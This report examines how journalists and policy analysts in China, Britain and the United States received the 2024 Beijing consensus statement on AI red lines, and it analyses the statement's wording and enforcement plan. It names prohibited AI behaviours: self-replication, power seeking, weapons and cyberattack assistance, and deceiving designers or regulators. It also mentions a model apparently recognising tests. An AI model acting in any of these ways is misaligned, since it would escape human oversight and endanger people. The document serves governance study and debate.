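# How the press and policymakers received the Beijing statement on AI red lines (March 2024)

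## What did the scientists agree in Beijing, and how was it published?

The Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence is a short declaration that two dozen scientists, policy experts and company executives from China and the West signed in Beijing in March 2024. They named five things that no AI system should do or be able to do, and asked governments for rules and institutions to keep developers from crossing those lines. The Chinese title translates as "Beijing AI Safety International Consensus" and does not mention red lines. The signatories could not enforce the statement, so its effect depended on whether reporters, policy specialists, companies and governments took it up.

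### The dialogues and their organisers

The statement came out of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists and governance experts. Four people convened the first meeting in October 2023: Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal; Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University in Beijing; Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley; and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the Chinese internet company Baidu who heads Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research (AIR). Bengio and Yao have both won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. More than 20 experts met over three days at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford, according to Tsinghua AIR's *Dean Ya-Qin Zhang Jointly Convened the International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023), and some of them signed a joint statement. The second meeting was in Beijing.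 Three more, in Venice, Shanghai and London, had taken place by June 2026, when Tsinghua University published *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration*.

FAR.AI, a US nonprofit that does AI safety research, organised the Ditchley meeting with Russell's research centre at Berkeley and the Ditchley Foundation, as it reported in *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023). Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk, who had helped develop that event, then founded the Safe AI Forum, which has run the series since. In March 2024 the Forum was still a project of FAR.AI, legally and financially. It became independent in the second half of that year, as FAR.AI notes in *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*. IDAIS says the Forum takes no money from corporate AI labs.

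The Chinese host was the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), which Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety*, count among China's government-backed research centres. The two sides describe the hosting a little differently. FAR.AI says the Safe AI Forum hosted the meeting with BAAI as its partner. Tsinghua AIR's *Hinton, Bengio, Zhang Ya-Qin, and Others Sign Consensus* (2024) says that an "Institute of Wisdom", evidently a clumsy translation of BAAI's Chinese name, initiated the dialogue, and that BAAI's founding chairman, Zhang Hongjiang, chaired it with Bengio.

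Diplomats call talks of this kind a Track II dialogue. Guest and Williams (2024), in *Topics for track IIs*, define it as non-governmental, informal and unofficial contact between private citizens or groups, as opposed to Track I, where governments negotiate. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, says in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) that such talks let academics and former officials explore matters that their governments may be unable or unwilling to discuss in public. Guest and Williams also mention "track 1.5", unofficial talks that some serving officials join. The Beijing meeting was Track II on its first day and came close to track 1.5 on its second, when officials joined the scientists. Participants in either form cannot commit a government to anything, but governments may still listen to them. Singer and colleagues say that academics in China often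 carry policy ideas to the leadership and frequently advise it.

### The five red lines

The signatories start from the premise that unsafe AI may pose "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes", through misuse or through loss of human control. They recall that scientists and governments worked together during the Cold War to avert nuclear catastrophe, and they offer red lines as a way to coordinate again. The five lines in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) are these:

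1. Autonomous replication or improvement. No AI system should be capable of copying or improving itself unless people explicitly approve and help. This covers exact copies and also the creation of new AI systems of similar or greater ability.
2. Power seeking. No AI system should act so as to "unduly increase" the power and influence it holds.
3. Assisting weapon development. No AI system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons convention.
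4. Cyberattacks. No AI system should be able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause "serious financial losses or equivalent harm".
5. Deception. No AI system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about how likely or how able it is to cross any of the other four lines.

The wording of the red lines is narrower than their headings suggest. The first allows a company to use AI to build better AI if people approve and take part. The fourth covers cyberattacks that a system carries out autonomously, so a criminal who directs an AI tool step by step through a hack does not obviously breach it. The fifth protects the other four, because a regulator cannot enforce a ban on self-copying against a system that reliably hides its ability to copy itself. It does not cover a chatbot that lies to a customer.

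The lines also differ in what would count as a breach. A model could cross the lines on replication, cyberattacks and deception in a laboratory, simply by being able to do these things, but it would cross the line on power seeking only by acting. The statement gives no number or test for its qualifying words ("unduly", "substantially", "serious", "consistently"). The signatories called the list non-exhaustive, promised to extend it at later dialogues, and asked for methods to "operationalize" the lines before there was a meaningful risk of any system crossing them.

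FAR.AI's announcement of the meeting, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), omits much of this detail. It describes the proposal as a prohibition on developing systems that can "autonomously replicate, improve, seek power or deceive their creators", or that enable weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks. Someone who read only the announcement would think the red line on deception is much broader than it is.

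### What the signatories asked of governments and companies

The red lines take up less than half of the statement. Most of the rest is a plan for enforcing them, and the plan requires much more than the lines themselves do.

The signatories called on governments to "immediately" require domestic developers to register AI models and training runs (the long computations that produce a model from data) above certain thresholds of computing power or capability. Registration is meant to let governments see the most advanced AI within their borders and give them the means to stop dangerous models from being distributed or operated. The signatories did not specify the thresholds.

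The boldest demand concerns market access. National regulators would first adopt requirements aligned across countries. An international audit would then determine whether each country's regulations met the common standard, and access to global markets would depend on the result. Because the audit would examine a country's rules, a careful company in a lax country could be shut out along with careless ones. The United States and China in particular would have to let an outside body judge their domestic law, with trade at stake. The signatories called for multilateral institutions and agreements with "enforcement mechanisms", but did not specify who would carry out the audits or deny access to countries that failed them.

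The signatories want developers to "convincingly demonstrate" that their systems will not cross the red lines, and they name rigorous testing, quantitative guarantees and mathematical proofs as ways to do so. Such a rule would put the burden of proof on developers, so a regulator could restrict a model without first showing that it is dangerous.

The signatories also called on AI developers and government funders to spend at least one third of their AI research and development budgets on safety. Some signatories asked for less when speaking for themselves. According to AI Safety in China, the newsletter of the Beijing-based AI safety organisation Concordia AI, Zhang Hongjiang supported a minimum of 10 or 15 per cent later in March, and Zhang Ya-Qin also publicly called for a minimum below one third.

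The statement is a set of non-binding recommendations, with no deadlines, penalties or procedure for checking who had followed them. No government or company adopted the text by signing it, and Concordia AI noted that the executives' signatures did not commit their companies to any concrete safety measure. AGORA, a database of AI governance documents that holds a copy of the text, marks it as "Enacted 2024-03-11". AGORA uses that category for a document that an organisation has issued, so the label does not mean that the statement has the force of law.

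### Who signed

Turing Award winners Bengio, Yao and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto head the list. Other computer scientists include Russell and Dawn Song from Berkeley, Dylan Hadfield-Menell from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Zeng Yi from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Yang Yaodong from Peking University. The list also includes BAAI's founding chairman, chairman and director.

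Two of the governance experts who signed, both Chinese, had notable access to the state. Fu Ying is a former vice minister of foreign affairs. Singer and colleagues describe Xue Lan, a dean at Tsinghua, as "an important external adviser to the powerful State Council", China's cabinet. The Western governance experts, such as the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Robert Trager of Oxford, came from universities.

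The signatories from industry included Zhang Peng, chief executive of the model developer Zhipu AI; Li Hang, head of research at TikTok's owner, ByteDance; Tian Tian, who runs the AI company RealAI; and the investor Edward Tian. None came from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic or any other Western developer of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems of the day. By affiliation, 13 of the 24 signatories were Chinese, 10 were Western and one was from Singapore.

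Concordia AI counted 24 signatories and wrote that they included "UK government officials". IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, a mirrored copy of the organisers' website, also lists 24 names for Beijing. A combined list of signatories to the first three statements marks 25 people as having signed in Beijing, adding McGurk of the Safe AI Forum. Neither list shows anyone with a post in the British government. The signatories with British affiliations are Trager and the philosopher Toby Ord, both at Oxford University. The closest to a public office is Kwok-Yan Lam's position at Singapore's AI Safety Institute.

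The organisers' list of signatories is not conclusive, because they have updated the job titles since 2024. They now list Hinton as a Nobel laureate, for example, but he won the prize seven months after the meeting. They could also have removed a temporary British government post. But Concordia AI named no official, and the claim of British government signatures may come from confusion with the 2023 Ditchley statement. Sana Khareghani, a former head of the UK Government Office for Artificial Intelligence, signed that statement but not the Beijing one. The claim is probably a mistake, and it is not evidence that the British government backed the text.

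### The meeting with Chinese officials

The two-day dialogue took place at the Aman Summer Palace, a Beijing hotel. On the first day, the scientists shared research agendas, discussed possible regulation and settled on the statement. On the second, according to FAR.AI, they met "senior Chinese officials and CEOs", presented the red lines and discussed existential risk and the need for international cooperation. FAR.AI names none of the officials and only one of the executives, Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of the AI company 01.AI, who is not a signatory. It wrote in its announcement that "officials expressed enthusiasm about the consensus statement".

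Two newspapers support the first part of this account, that officials were there. The Financial Times reported in *Chinese and western scientists identify ‘red lines’ on AI risks* that Chinese government officials attended the meeting, and interpreted their presence as tacit endorsement. That September, Meaghan Tobin wrote in a New York Times article about the Venice dialogue that the group had "briefed senior Chinese government officials" in Beijing. Neither article names the officials or gives their ministries or ranks, and either newspaper may have got the information from the organisers or participants. Tsinghua AIR describes a closed-door forum of more than 30 experts and does not mention serving officials.

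Only the organisers have reported that officials were enthusiastic. No statement by an official who attended has come to light, though one may exist, and officials may well speak warmly at a closed meeting without leaving a record. But hosts who hope to influence a government also have good reason to report that it was pleased. The most reasonable conclusion is that some officials of unknown seniority heard the proposal and that the organisers came away encouraged.

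### From the closed room to the public

The officials heard the proposal before the public did. The scientists met on 10 and 11 March 2024, and AGORA dates the text to 11 March. The Financial Times wrote that the group issued the statement "in the days after the meeting". FAR.AI's announcement is dated 17 March. The newspaper's report appeared around 18 March, judging by an excerpt on Slashdot, a technology news site.

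Tsinghua AIR published its English-language notice on 24 March, nearly two weeks after the meeting. The institute reported in the headline that Hinton, Bengio, Zhang Ya-Qin and others had signed a consensus, and in the text it described collaboration on "AI security" (the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security). The notice names several eminent participants but does not include any of the five red lines.

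## How did Western and Chinese media report the statement?

The Financial Times is the only news organisation that clearly did its own reporting on the meeting in March 2024. Largely because of that newspaper, English-language readers had known about the statement for almost a week when Tsinghua published its notice on 24 March. Searches found no other original coverage. They included the South China Morning Post by name, but not Reuters, Time or The Economist, so any of those three may have run a report.

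### The Financial Times report

The newspaper led with a comparison to the Cold War, reporting that Western and Chinese scientists had issued "a stark warning" that managing the risks of AI would take cooperation like the effort to avoid nuclear conflict. The comparison fills only two sentences of the statement, but it mattered to the signatories as much as the coverage suggested. IDAIS displays those two sentences on its website, in English and Chinese, to represent the whole text.

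The Financial Times brought up the rivalry between China and the United States, although the English text of the statement mentions neither country. It described the Beijing dialogue as part of an academic effort to bring "the world's two technology superpowers" together. It also reported that Presidents Biden and Xi had agreed in November 2023 to start a dialogue on AI, that 28 nations, including China, had made broad commitments at the British government's AI Safety Summit the same month, and that leading AI companies had met Chinese experts in private.

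The reporters quoted four of the five red lines: those on self-copying and self-improvement, power seeking, weapons, and cyberattacks. They left out the one on deception, which protects the other four, and the entire enforcement plan. Leaving out the enforcement plan is strange for a business newspaper, since the signatories wanted to make access to global markets depend on an international audit.

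The article calls the signatories "academics" and "scientists" and names Hinton, Bengio, Russell and Yao. It does not mention that Chinese executives and a former Chinese vice minister also signed.

Bengio's quotation partly makes up for the missing plan. He told the newspaper that the discussion had centred on red lines that "governments around the world should impose". FAR.AI's announcement, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, quotes Bengio on the need for leading AI countries to collaborate but does not include this remark, so the reporters had another source, perhaps Bengio himself.

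### "Tacit official endorsement"

The Financial Times article's boldest claim was that the presence of Chinese officials was "a signal of tacit official endorsement for the forum and its outcomes". The newspaper quoted no official and did not attribute this reading to anyone, so it is best treated as the reporters' own inference. The claim covers both the forum and the statement that came out of it, but the evidence of endorsement is much stronger for the forum.

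A government-backed institute hosted the dialogue in Beijing, and serving officials attended part of it. They are unlikely to have joined a closed meeting with foreigners about a sensitive technology if their superiors had objected, so their presence suggests that their superiors allowed it and were probably interested.

The officials' attendance is little evidence of what they thought of the red lines. FAR.AI dates the text to the day before they came, so unless they had seen a draft, they agreed to come before knowing what the scientists would propose. People who come to hear a proposal may like it, dislike it or simply want to know what it is. And no official could accept an international audit of Chinese law on China's behalf just by attending.

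A Slashdot reader, commenting on the site's excerpt from the article, suggested instead that attendance meant "we're watching", and added that American and Russian physicists had kept talking during the Cold War while two unhappy governments looked on. This explanation fits the known facts as well as the newspaper's does, though an anonymous comment is not evidence about Beijing. The officials' enthusiasm, as the organisers described it, would favour the newspaper's explanation if anyone else had confirmed it, but the article does not mention that enthusiasm.

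No explicit endorsement of the statement from March 2024 has come to light. An endorsement would have left a record, such as a named official praising the text, a ministry welcoming it or a report by the state news agency Xinhua. According to AI Safety in China, Premier Li Qiang visited BAAI in Beijing on 13 March, two days after the dialogue ended there, and discussed the importance of AI for future economic development. The visit was an opportunity to mention the dialogue, but no report that he did so has turned up. This counts for little, because the statement may not have been public yet.

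The inference is hard to test because a "tacit" endorsement leaves no documents. The lack of documents therefore doesn't refute the newspaper's claim about the "outcomes", but attendance alone isn't enough to confirm it.

### How other Western outlets used the report

Slashdot posted the opening of the article on 18 March. The excerpt ends at the sentence about endorsement, so it includes the inference about Beijing but none of the quoted red lines. It mentions bioweapons and cyberattacks only in passing.

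Many who commented were sceptical. One argued that the nuclear powers had cooperated to protect their monopoly and because they feared retaliation. Another pointed out that Cold War treaties worked partly because countries could detect secret nuclear tests, whereas nobody can detect the use of AI in that way. The signatories wanted governments to register large training runs, which partly answers this objection, but the newspaper had not reported this proposal.

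Hi-Network's *Western and Chinese researchers identify red lines to prevent AI existential risks* paraphrases the Financial Times, which it credits. It changes "stark warning" to "harsh warning" and repeats the inference about official support.

Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’* (2024) took most of its quotations from the Financial Times without crediting the newspaper, as their spelling shows. The signatories wrote "Cold War", "coordination" and "cyberattacks". The Financial Times changed these to "cold war", "co-ordination" and "cyber attacks", and Silicon UK's quotations have the same spellings, although the site capitalises "Cold War" in its own prose. Its writer also looked beyond the newspaper's report, and included the red line on deception and a remark by Toby Ord, a signatory, who had found "remarkable agreement" at the forum. Silicon UK did not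 mention the Chinese officials.

Eugene van der Watt reproduced all five red lines from the statement, with their headings and original spelling, in DailyAI's *Western, Chinese scientists draw AI development ‘red lines’* (2024), published on 20 March. He had probably read the newspaper too, since he described Yao in exactly the same words. He also quoted Bengio as saying that science does not know how to make artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that equals or surpasses humans) safe. That remark is in neither the newspaper nor FAR.AI's announcement, and van der Watt did not say where he found it.

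He was also the only one of these writers to ask whether the red lines were realistic, and he thought AI would probably cross them. He wrote that Microsoft's Copilot chatbot had already produced messages telling people to worship it, and that output from Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus had suggested it could tell when it was being tested. Neither example fits the wording he had just reproduced, since neither shows an AI gaining power or consistently misleading its designers.

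Van der Watt's point about governments is better. He thought it naive to assume that China and the Western powers were not already using AI to design weapons or automate cyberattacks. He offered no evidence, but his concern is valid because the signatories rely on governments to enforce limits that those governments may want to break. He also noted that the dialogue did not include people like Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who had called the idea of existential risk from AI "preposterously ridiculous". Their absence makes the agreement Ord observed a little less remarkable.

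None of these outlets reported the registration scheme, the audit or the spending demand. Readers who relied on them would have thought the statement was a list of prohibitions and had little idea how the signatories meant to enforce it.

### Coverage in China

Even less coverage has turned up in Chinese. Six Chinese-language searches found no announcement by BAAI and no report from March 2024 in the state, commercial or technology press. The only Chinese account found is the four-sentence notice by Tsinghua AIR about its own dean's attendance, which doesn't show how the Chinese press covered the statement. Such reports may well exist, because Chinese institutions publish much of their news on the messaging platform WeChat, which outside search engines cover poorly.

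In its notice, the institute called the event the first high-level closed-door forum on AI security in China. According to the headline, the dialogue established "a platform" for international cooperation, and the text credited BAAI with initiating it. The notice mentioned neither the earlier Ditchley meeting nor the Safe AI Forum. A reader would have taken the dialogue for a new Chinese initiative with distinguished foreign guests.

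The institute named eight people, five of them Chinese, including Fu Ying and Xue Lan. The Financial Times named four signatories, of whom only Yao is Chinese. Both publishers presumably chose names that their readers would recognise. But the newspaper's selection hid how many of the signatories were Chinese, and it left out Fu Ying, who was a better sign of official sympathy than the unnamed visitors.

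| Publisher | What the headline stresses | Red lines reported | Existential risk | Serving officials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial Times | Scientists identify red lines | Four | Quoted from the statement | Present, read as tacit endorsement |
| Silicon UK | Researchers identify red lines | Five | Quoted from the statement | Not mentioned |
| DailyAI | Scientists draw red lines | Five, in full | Discussed and partly disputed | Not mentioned |
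| Tsinghua AIR | A signed consensus and a platform for cooperation | None | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

The Chinese version on the IDAIS website keeps the Cold War passage's comparison with thermonuclear catastrophe, though it uses "cooperation" (*hezuo*) where the English has "coordination". The organisers had therefore not toned down at least this passage for Chinese readers. The institute left the danger out of its own notice, perhaps out of caution or for brevity.

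The institute's account does not mention senior officials, which bears on whether the statement had official endorsement. The institute wanted to show its dean in eminent company, so it had good reason to mention them if it was free to do so. Perhaps the rules of a closed meeting prevented it. If so, the officials were not using their attendance to signal anything to the Chinese public.

The statement's English and Chinese titles differ in much the same way as the coverage. The English title's reference to "red lines" shows that the signatories want limits, while the Chinese title's reference to a "Beijing" consensus shows that people from several countries agreed on something in Beijing. The Chinese title credits the host city, and a Chinese institution could announce it without mentioning any prohibitions. This difference may not mean much, since international documents are often named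 after the place where people signed them.

### How the press recalled the meeting later

Journalists wrote about the Beijing meeting again when the scientists reconvened in Venice in September 2024. FAR.AI's release, *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), described the new dialogue as work on enforcing the Beijing red lines. The trade news site IT-Online repeated that description almost word for word.

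*A.I. Pioneers Call for Protections Against 'Catastrophic Risks'*, in The New York Times, has one sentence on Beijing, which says that the group met there earlier in the year and briefed senior Chinese officials. "Briefed" is more careful than "endorsement" because it describes what the scientists did without implying that the officials agreed. The article presents red lines as something that national safety authorities would agree on in future, and gives self-copying and deception as examples. It does not mention that many of the same scientists had listed both in the Beijing statement six months earlier.

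Fortune mentioned the list of red lines but got its date and wording wrong. Marco Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024), in *AI could soon be beyond our control*, placed the Beijing meeting "last year". It took place in March 2024, and he may have confused it with the Ditchley meeting of October 2023. He also quoted the red lines "as laid out in a statement by top scientists", but the wording he quoted comes from a summary by FAR.AI, one of the organisers, which states the red line on deception more loosely than the statement does.

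Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* gives the correct year for the Beijing dialogue but says the first dialogue was held at Bletchley Park, where the British government held its summit, instead of Ditchley Park. Noema is the magazine of the Berggruen Institute, which co-hosted the Venice dialogue, so the account came from an interested party. The magazine compared the dialogues to a Cold War conference of scientists that won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. The signatories had also appealed to the Cold War.

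A Chinese news report that recalls the statement comes from July 2025, after the fourth dialogue, in Shanghai. Gu Yu wrote it for Huanqiu, the website of the state-run newspaper Global Times. In *“AI Godfather” Hinton, Andrew Yao and other scientists* (2025), Gu calls the 2024 text the "Beijing Consensus" and the new one the "Shanghai Consensus". (In English, "Beijing Consensus" usually means something unrelated, China's model of state-led economic development.)

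Gu's short summary of the Beijing statement lists the definition of risks, governance, evaluation and cooperation. These match the main parts of the statement, so the summary covers more of it than the Western reports of March 2024 did. Gu writes that the signatories urged the industry to put a *jinguzhou* on AI, and does not use the term "red lines". In the novel *Journey to the West*, the *jinguzhou* is the spell that tightens a band around the Monkey King's head when he misbehaves. In everyday Chinese, the word means a strict constraint.

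But Gu uses the metaphor with a different emphasis, presenting the Beijing text as being about preventing misuse and the Shanghai text as being about keeping advanced AI under human control. In Beijing, the scientists had already warned of losing control of AI, and their red lines on self-copying, power seeking and deception are mostly about that risk. Gu also describes them as appealing to industry, although they addressed most of their demands to governments. Loss of control was evidently not a taboo subject in the state-run press by then, since Gu openly reports the Shanghai warning of catastrophic risk.

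Tsinghua's account of the Beijing meeting has also changed. Tsinghua AIR once introduced the meeting as a Chinese first, but in *Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin* (2026), a notice about the London dialogue, the institute calls it "IDAIS-Beijing", the second of five meetings in a series that four scientists started. The institute now credits the Safe AI Forum as an organiser of the London meeting, and the notice's headline is about preventing AI-driven attacks from doing widespread harm to society.

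## How did policy specialists in China, the United Kingdom and the United States respond?

Few policy specialists wrote about the statement, and several of those who did had signed it or worked closely with people who had. The fullest discussion took place in China. American analysts mostly cited the text as evidence of what Chinese scientists think, and hardly any British response has turned up.

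### China

Concordia AI, which had not signed the statement, published the earliest expert assessment found for this report. It wrote in AI Safety in China that the consensus could provide "the foundations for governments to agree on AI red lines" and to draw up tests and standards for applying them, but that the text had no binding requirements. It also singled out Zhang Peng of Zhipu AI and Li Hang of ByteDance, who had not previously expressed major concern about frontier AI, which made their support more newsworthy than Bengio's or Yao's.

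Concordia AI advises on AI safety in China, promotes international cooperation on the subject, and co-hosted a safety forum at BAAI's conference in 2023. This work gave it good reason to welcome the statement, so its caveat is more credible than its optimism.

Two Chinese signatories, Xue Lan and Zhang Hongjiang, spoke about AI safety again within weeks. Concordia AI summarised their remarks and thought them probably the strongest either had made in public on the subject. On 19 March, in an interview with China Newsweek, a magazine of the state-run China News Service, Xue argued for international "bottom lines" on safety. He said that countries have an obvious common interest in not losing control of AI. In his view, they might agree on global rules about that, as they have for civil aviation, while each country governs the risks of everyday use itself. He also called for a ban on military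 uses of AI, which the Beijing statement does not request.

Zhang told a round table that all future AI models should undergo safety or security certification. He also said at least 10 or 15 per cent of AI research budgets should go to safety, citing the possibility of human extinction and saying that makers of nuclear power equipment spend 95 per cent of theirs on it. He had just signed the Beijing statement, which gives a higher figure of one third, and had earlier signed the 2023 Ditchley statement, which gives the same figure. He may therefore have accepted one third as the group's position while privately thinking a lower figure more realistic.

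Neither man names the Beijing statement in Concordia AI's summaries, though the full remarks may mention it. Zhang came closest on 24 March at the China Development Forum, when he called for preventing AI from crossing certain red lines and said this would take more cooperation between governments and scientists. A vice minister of science and technology also spoke at the forum.

The phrase "red lines" is weak evidence that he was referring to the statement. In *The State of AI Safety in China* (May 2024), Jason Zhou, Kwan Yee Ng and Brian Tse of Concordia AI report that Premier Li Qiang had discussed red lines for AI at Davos in January. They also describe a Chinese standard on generative AI, finalised in February, that lists deception, self-replication, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons as long-term risks but includes no concrete measures against them. Much of the statement's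 list had therefore appeared in an official Chinese document before the scientists met.

Zhou and colleagues attribute the consensus on red lines to "a small but influential group of Chinese experts". They write that the idea of a minimum share of staff or funding for safety had been almost absent from Chinese debate but was gaining support, mainly within that group. They cite Zhang Hongjiang, Zhang Ya-Qin and Kai-Fu Lee, who gave figures between 10 and 20 per cent. Two of the three had signed the statement and the third had met the scientists in Beijing, so these examples are little evidence that the idea had spread beyond people involved in the dialogue.

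The most detailed Chinese criticism also came from a signatory, Zeng Yi. In *Rethinking the Redlines Against AI Existential Risks*, he, Guan and colleagues summarize the Beijing statement's five red lines. They acknowledge that the statement is a first step, but they call the lines "somewhat ad hoc" and find no theoretical framework to explain or justify them.

Their own framework starts from how a catastrophe would unfold. Something triggers a failure in an AI system, the system begins to do harm, and the harm spreads until it threatens humanity. Red lines should filter out the triggers, help people react quickly to failures, and slow the spread of harm. Zeng and colleagues propose four:

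- AI must not bypass or mislead human oversight.
- AI must not help anyone take mass action against people without their consent, such as mass surveillance or manipulation.
- AI must not change the operating rules of infrastructure, such as energy and financial systems, unless people authorise it.
- AI must not independently research technologies that endanger humanity or clearly lack benefits for it.

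They place the Beijing red lines on deception and power seeking under oversight, the one on cyberattacks under infrastructure, and those on self-copying and weapons under research. The rule on mass action is new.

The Beijing statement forbids AI to give people substantial help in designing weapons of mass destruction, whereas Zeng and colleagues' rule on research covers only what AI does independently. An AI that coached a terrorist through a weapon design would break the Beijing rule, but Zeng and colleagues would probably have to rely on their rule about mass action to forbid it. Their proposal has a better rationale than the Beijing list, but it would be no easier to test because, as they admit, terms such as "critical decisions" still need definitions.

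### The United Kingdom

The main policy article found about Britain came from an American think tank, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. In *How the UK Should Engage China at AI's Frontier*, Singer (2024) urged Foreign Secretary David Lammy to raise AI safety in Beijing. The article appeared on 18 October, as Lammy began a two-day visit to China.

Singer argued that neither country wants terrorists to use AI to build bioweapons, or powerful AI systems to deceive their developers. He pointed to consensus statements signed by leading scientists from both sides, including Turing Award winners, as evidence of a "surprising convergence" between Chinese and Western views. He considered the scientists' proposals practical and unlikely to strengthen China's offensive capabilities.

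Singer did not mention IDAIS, the Beijing meeting or red lines. He recommended three steps: agreements on emergency preparedness, a framework for assuring safety, and independent research on how to verify safety claims. All three come from the statement that the scientists signed in Venice in September 2024. That statement, as reproduced by Noema, requires developers to prove to their national authorities that their systems respect red lines, such as the Beijing ones. Singer's article is therefore connected to the Beijing statement only through the Venice one.

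Singer signed none of the statements. Carnegie's president, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, signed the Venice one, according to the organisers' page, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*. Singer was recommending proposals that the head of his institution had endorsed, though Carnegie says it takes no institutional positions.

No assessment of the Beijing statement by a British think tank has been found. Silicon UK quoted praise from Toby Ord, one of the two Oxford signatories, but he was describing a discussion he had taken part in, so his praise is not independent. No public comment by Robert Trager, the other Oxford signatory, has been found.

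### The United States

Matt Sheehan, also of Carnegie, made the clearest direct reference to the statement of any American analyst. In *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing*, Sheehan (2024) wrote that for years outsiders could not tell whether Chinese scientists and policymakers shared Western fears of catastrophic AI. By August 2024 he saw "mounting evidence" that they did. That evidence included the Beijing statement, research papers, speeches and a Communist Party decision in July that called for a system to oversee AI safety. Like Concordia AI, he noted that Zhipu's chief executive had signed the statement.

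Sheehan cited the statement as evidence of what its Chinese signatories believed. He did not assess it as a policy proposal or describe the individual red lines or the plan for enforcing them. His policy conclusions were much more modest than the signatories' demands. He thought China's leaders were at least as worried about falling further behind the United States as about safety, and he called binding international agreements on frontier AI "a long shot". He saw more hope for narrow technical cooperation on testing for dangers and reducing them.

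In May 2024, Guest and Williams of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a US think tank, also cited the statement in a footnote. They knew of fewer warnings about catastrophic risk from the heads of Chinese AI companies than from the heads of American ones, and they gave the statement's corporate signatories as an example. In the main text, they recommended consensus on red lines as a topic for Track II talks. They thought participants could discuss it with little danger of revealing how to build powerful AI or what their countries' systems could do.

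Searches found no sign that Brookings, RAND, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) or the Center for Strategic and International Studies, four other American think tanks, referred directly to the statement. The first three published similar ideas. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) also lists defining red lines among the lower-risk topics for engagement. But its red lines are thresholds at which a system's dangerous abilities or tendencies deserve "higher concern", whereas the Beijing signatories meant things that no system should do or be able to do. The United States and China could agree on RAND's thresholds without agreeing to prohibit anything.

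Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* suggests that red lines might enter an official dialogue "eventually", after the two governments have gradually rebuilt some trust. The Beijing signatories, by contrast, wanted governments to start registering models immediately, and hoped red lines would themselves help countries coordinate.

In April, CNAS (2024) proposed a US-China working group that could build on the Bletchley Declaration from Britain's 2023 summit. Both governments had signed the declaration, which made it an easier starting point for official talks than a statement by scientists.

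Brookings, at least, had ready access to one of the signatories, Fu Ying. Its *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* (2024) describes how Brookings had run its own unofficial talks on AI and national security with a Tsinghua University centre for five years. Singer and colleagues identify Fu as the centre's head.

The only mention of the IDAIS text found at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology is an entry in AGORA, a database run by the centre's Emerging Technology Observatory. The entry marks the text as "enacted" and as applying primarily to government, so a hasty reader could take it for an international agreement in force. That misreading is less likely because the entry also attributes the text to a "multinational initiative or organization" and summarises it as one that "encourages" governance. AGORA catalogues documents, so the entry does not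 imply endorsement.

### Objections and replies

Few critics addressed the Beijing statement itself. Most of the relevant objections concern dialogues in general, a later IDAIS statement, or Western analysts' interpretation of Chinese views.

Before the Beijing meeting, Guest, Aird and Heide (2023) questioned in *International AI safety dialogues* whether Chinese scientists at such meetings could speak freely, or for anyone but themselves. They expected Chinese participants to have closer government ties than Americans on average, which might limit what they could say and affect how foreigners interpreted it. The third author, Fynn Heide, later co-founded the Safe AI Forum, so one of the Beijing meeting's organisers understood the problem well.

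The three authors had advised organisers to choose a relatively neutral location, such as Singapore or Switzerland. Heide's organisation instead held the second dialogue in Beijing, with the government-backed BAAI. This probably made it easier to meet senior Chinese officials, but it also made it harder to judge how independent the Chinese participants were. Government ties also have an advantage. Sheehan argues that senior academics often have more say over policy in China than in the United States.

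Alex Colville argues more broadly against optimism in the China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025). He does not mention IDAIS, but he disputes Sheehan and Singer's view that Chinese and Western ideas of AI safety are converging. He argues that the Party's political goals constrain Chinese scientists and companies, and that official "AI safety" includes censorship. A Chinese standard published in March 2025 lists 31 main risks, with violations of "core socialist values" at the top. Colville also asked a Zhipu chatbot about Taiwan's democratisation, and it replied that there was no such thing.

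Colville's evidence shows that people who agree on the word "safety" may mean different things by it. This is less of a problem for the Beijing statement, which describes specific behaviour such as self-copying and cyberattacks and includes nothing on political content. He thinks scientists and policymakers are right to seek dialogue on catastrophic risks.

A related suspicion is that such talks mainly benefit China. Guest and Williams report that US policymakers sometimes complain that they have to make concessions just to get a dialogue with China. They also warn that exchanges about safety can spread useful technology, because some methods that make AI safer also make it more useful. Singer and colleagues suspect that the Chinese government backed China's AI safety association, whose leading figures include several signatories, mainly to gain a part in global discussions. None of them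 made these points about the Beijing statement.

The concern about technology applies to some parts of the statement more than others. People can discuss which behaviour to forbid without revealing how to build anything. The danger is greater with the visiting researcher programmes and stronger international network of technical researchers that the signatories also called for. Guest and Williams would reduce it by restricting technical exchanges to safety methods that do little to make AI more capable.

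The closest published criticism about vagueness concerns the Venice statement, which the news site Futurism called "relatively vague" about what the risks are and how they might arise. The Beijing statement is more specific about dangers, but it could draw a similar complaint because its qualifying words are undefined. The signatories had partly conceded this point by asking for methods to make the red lines testable.

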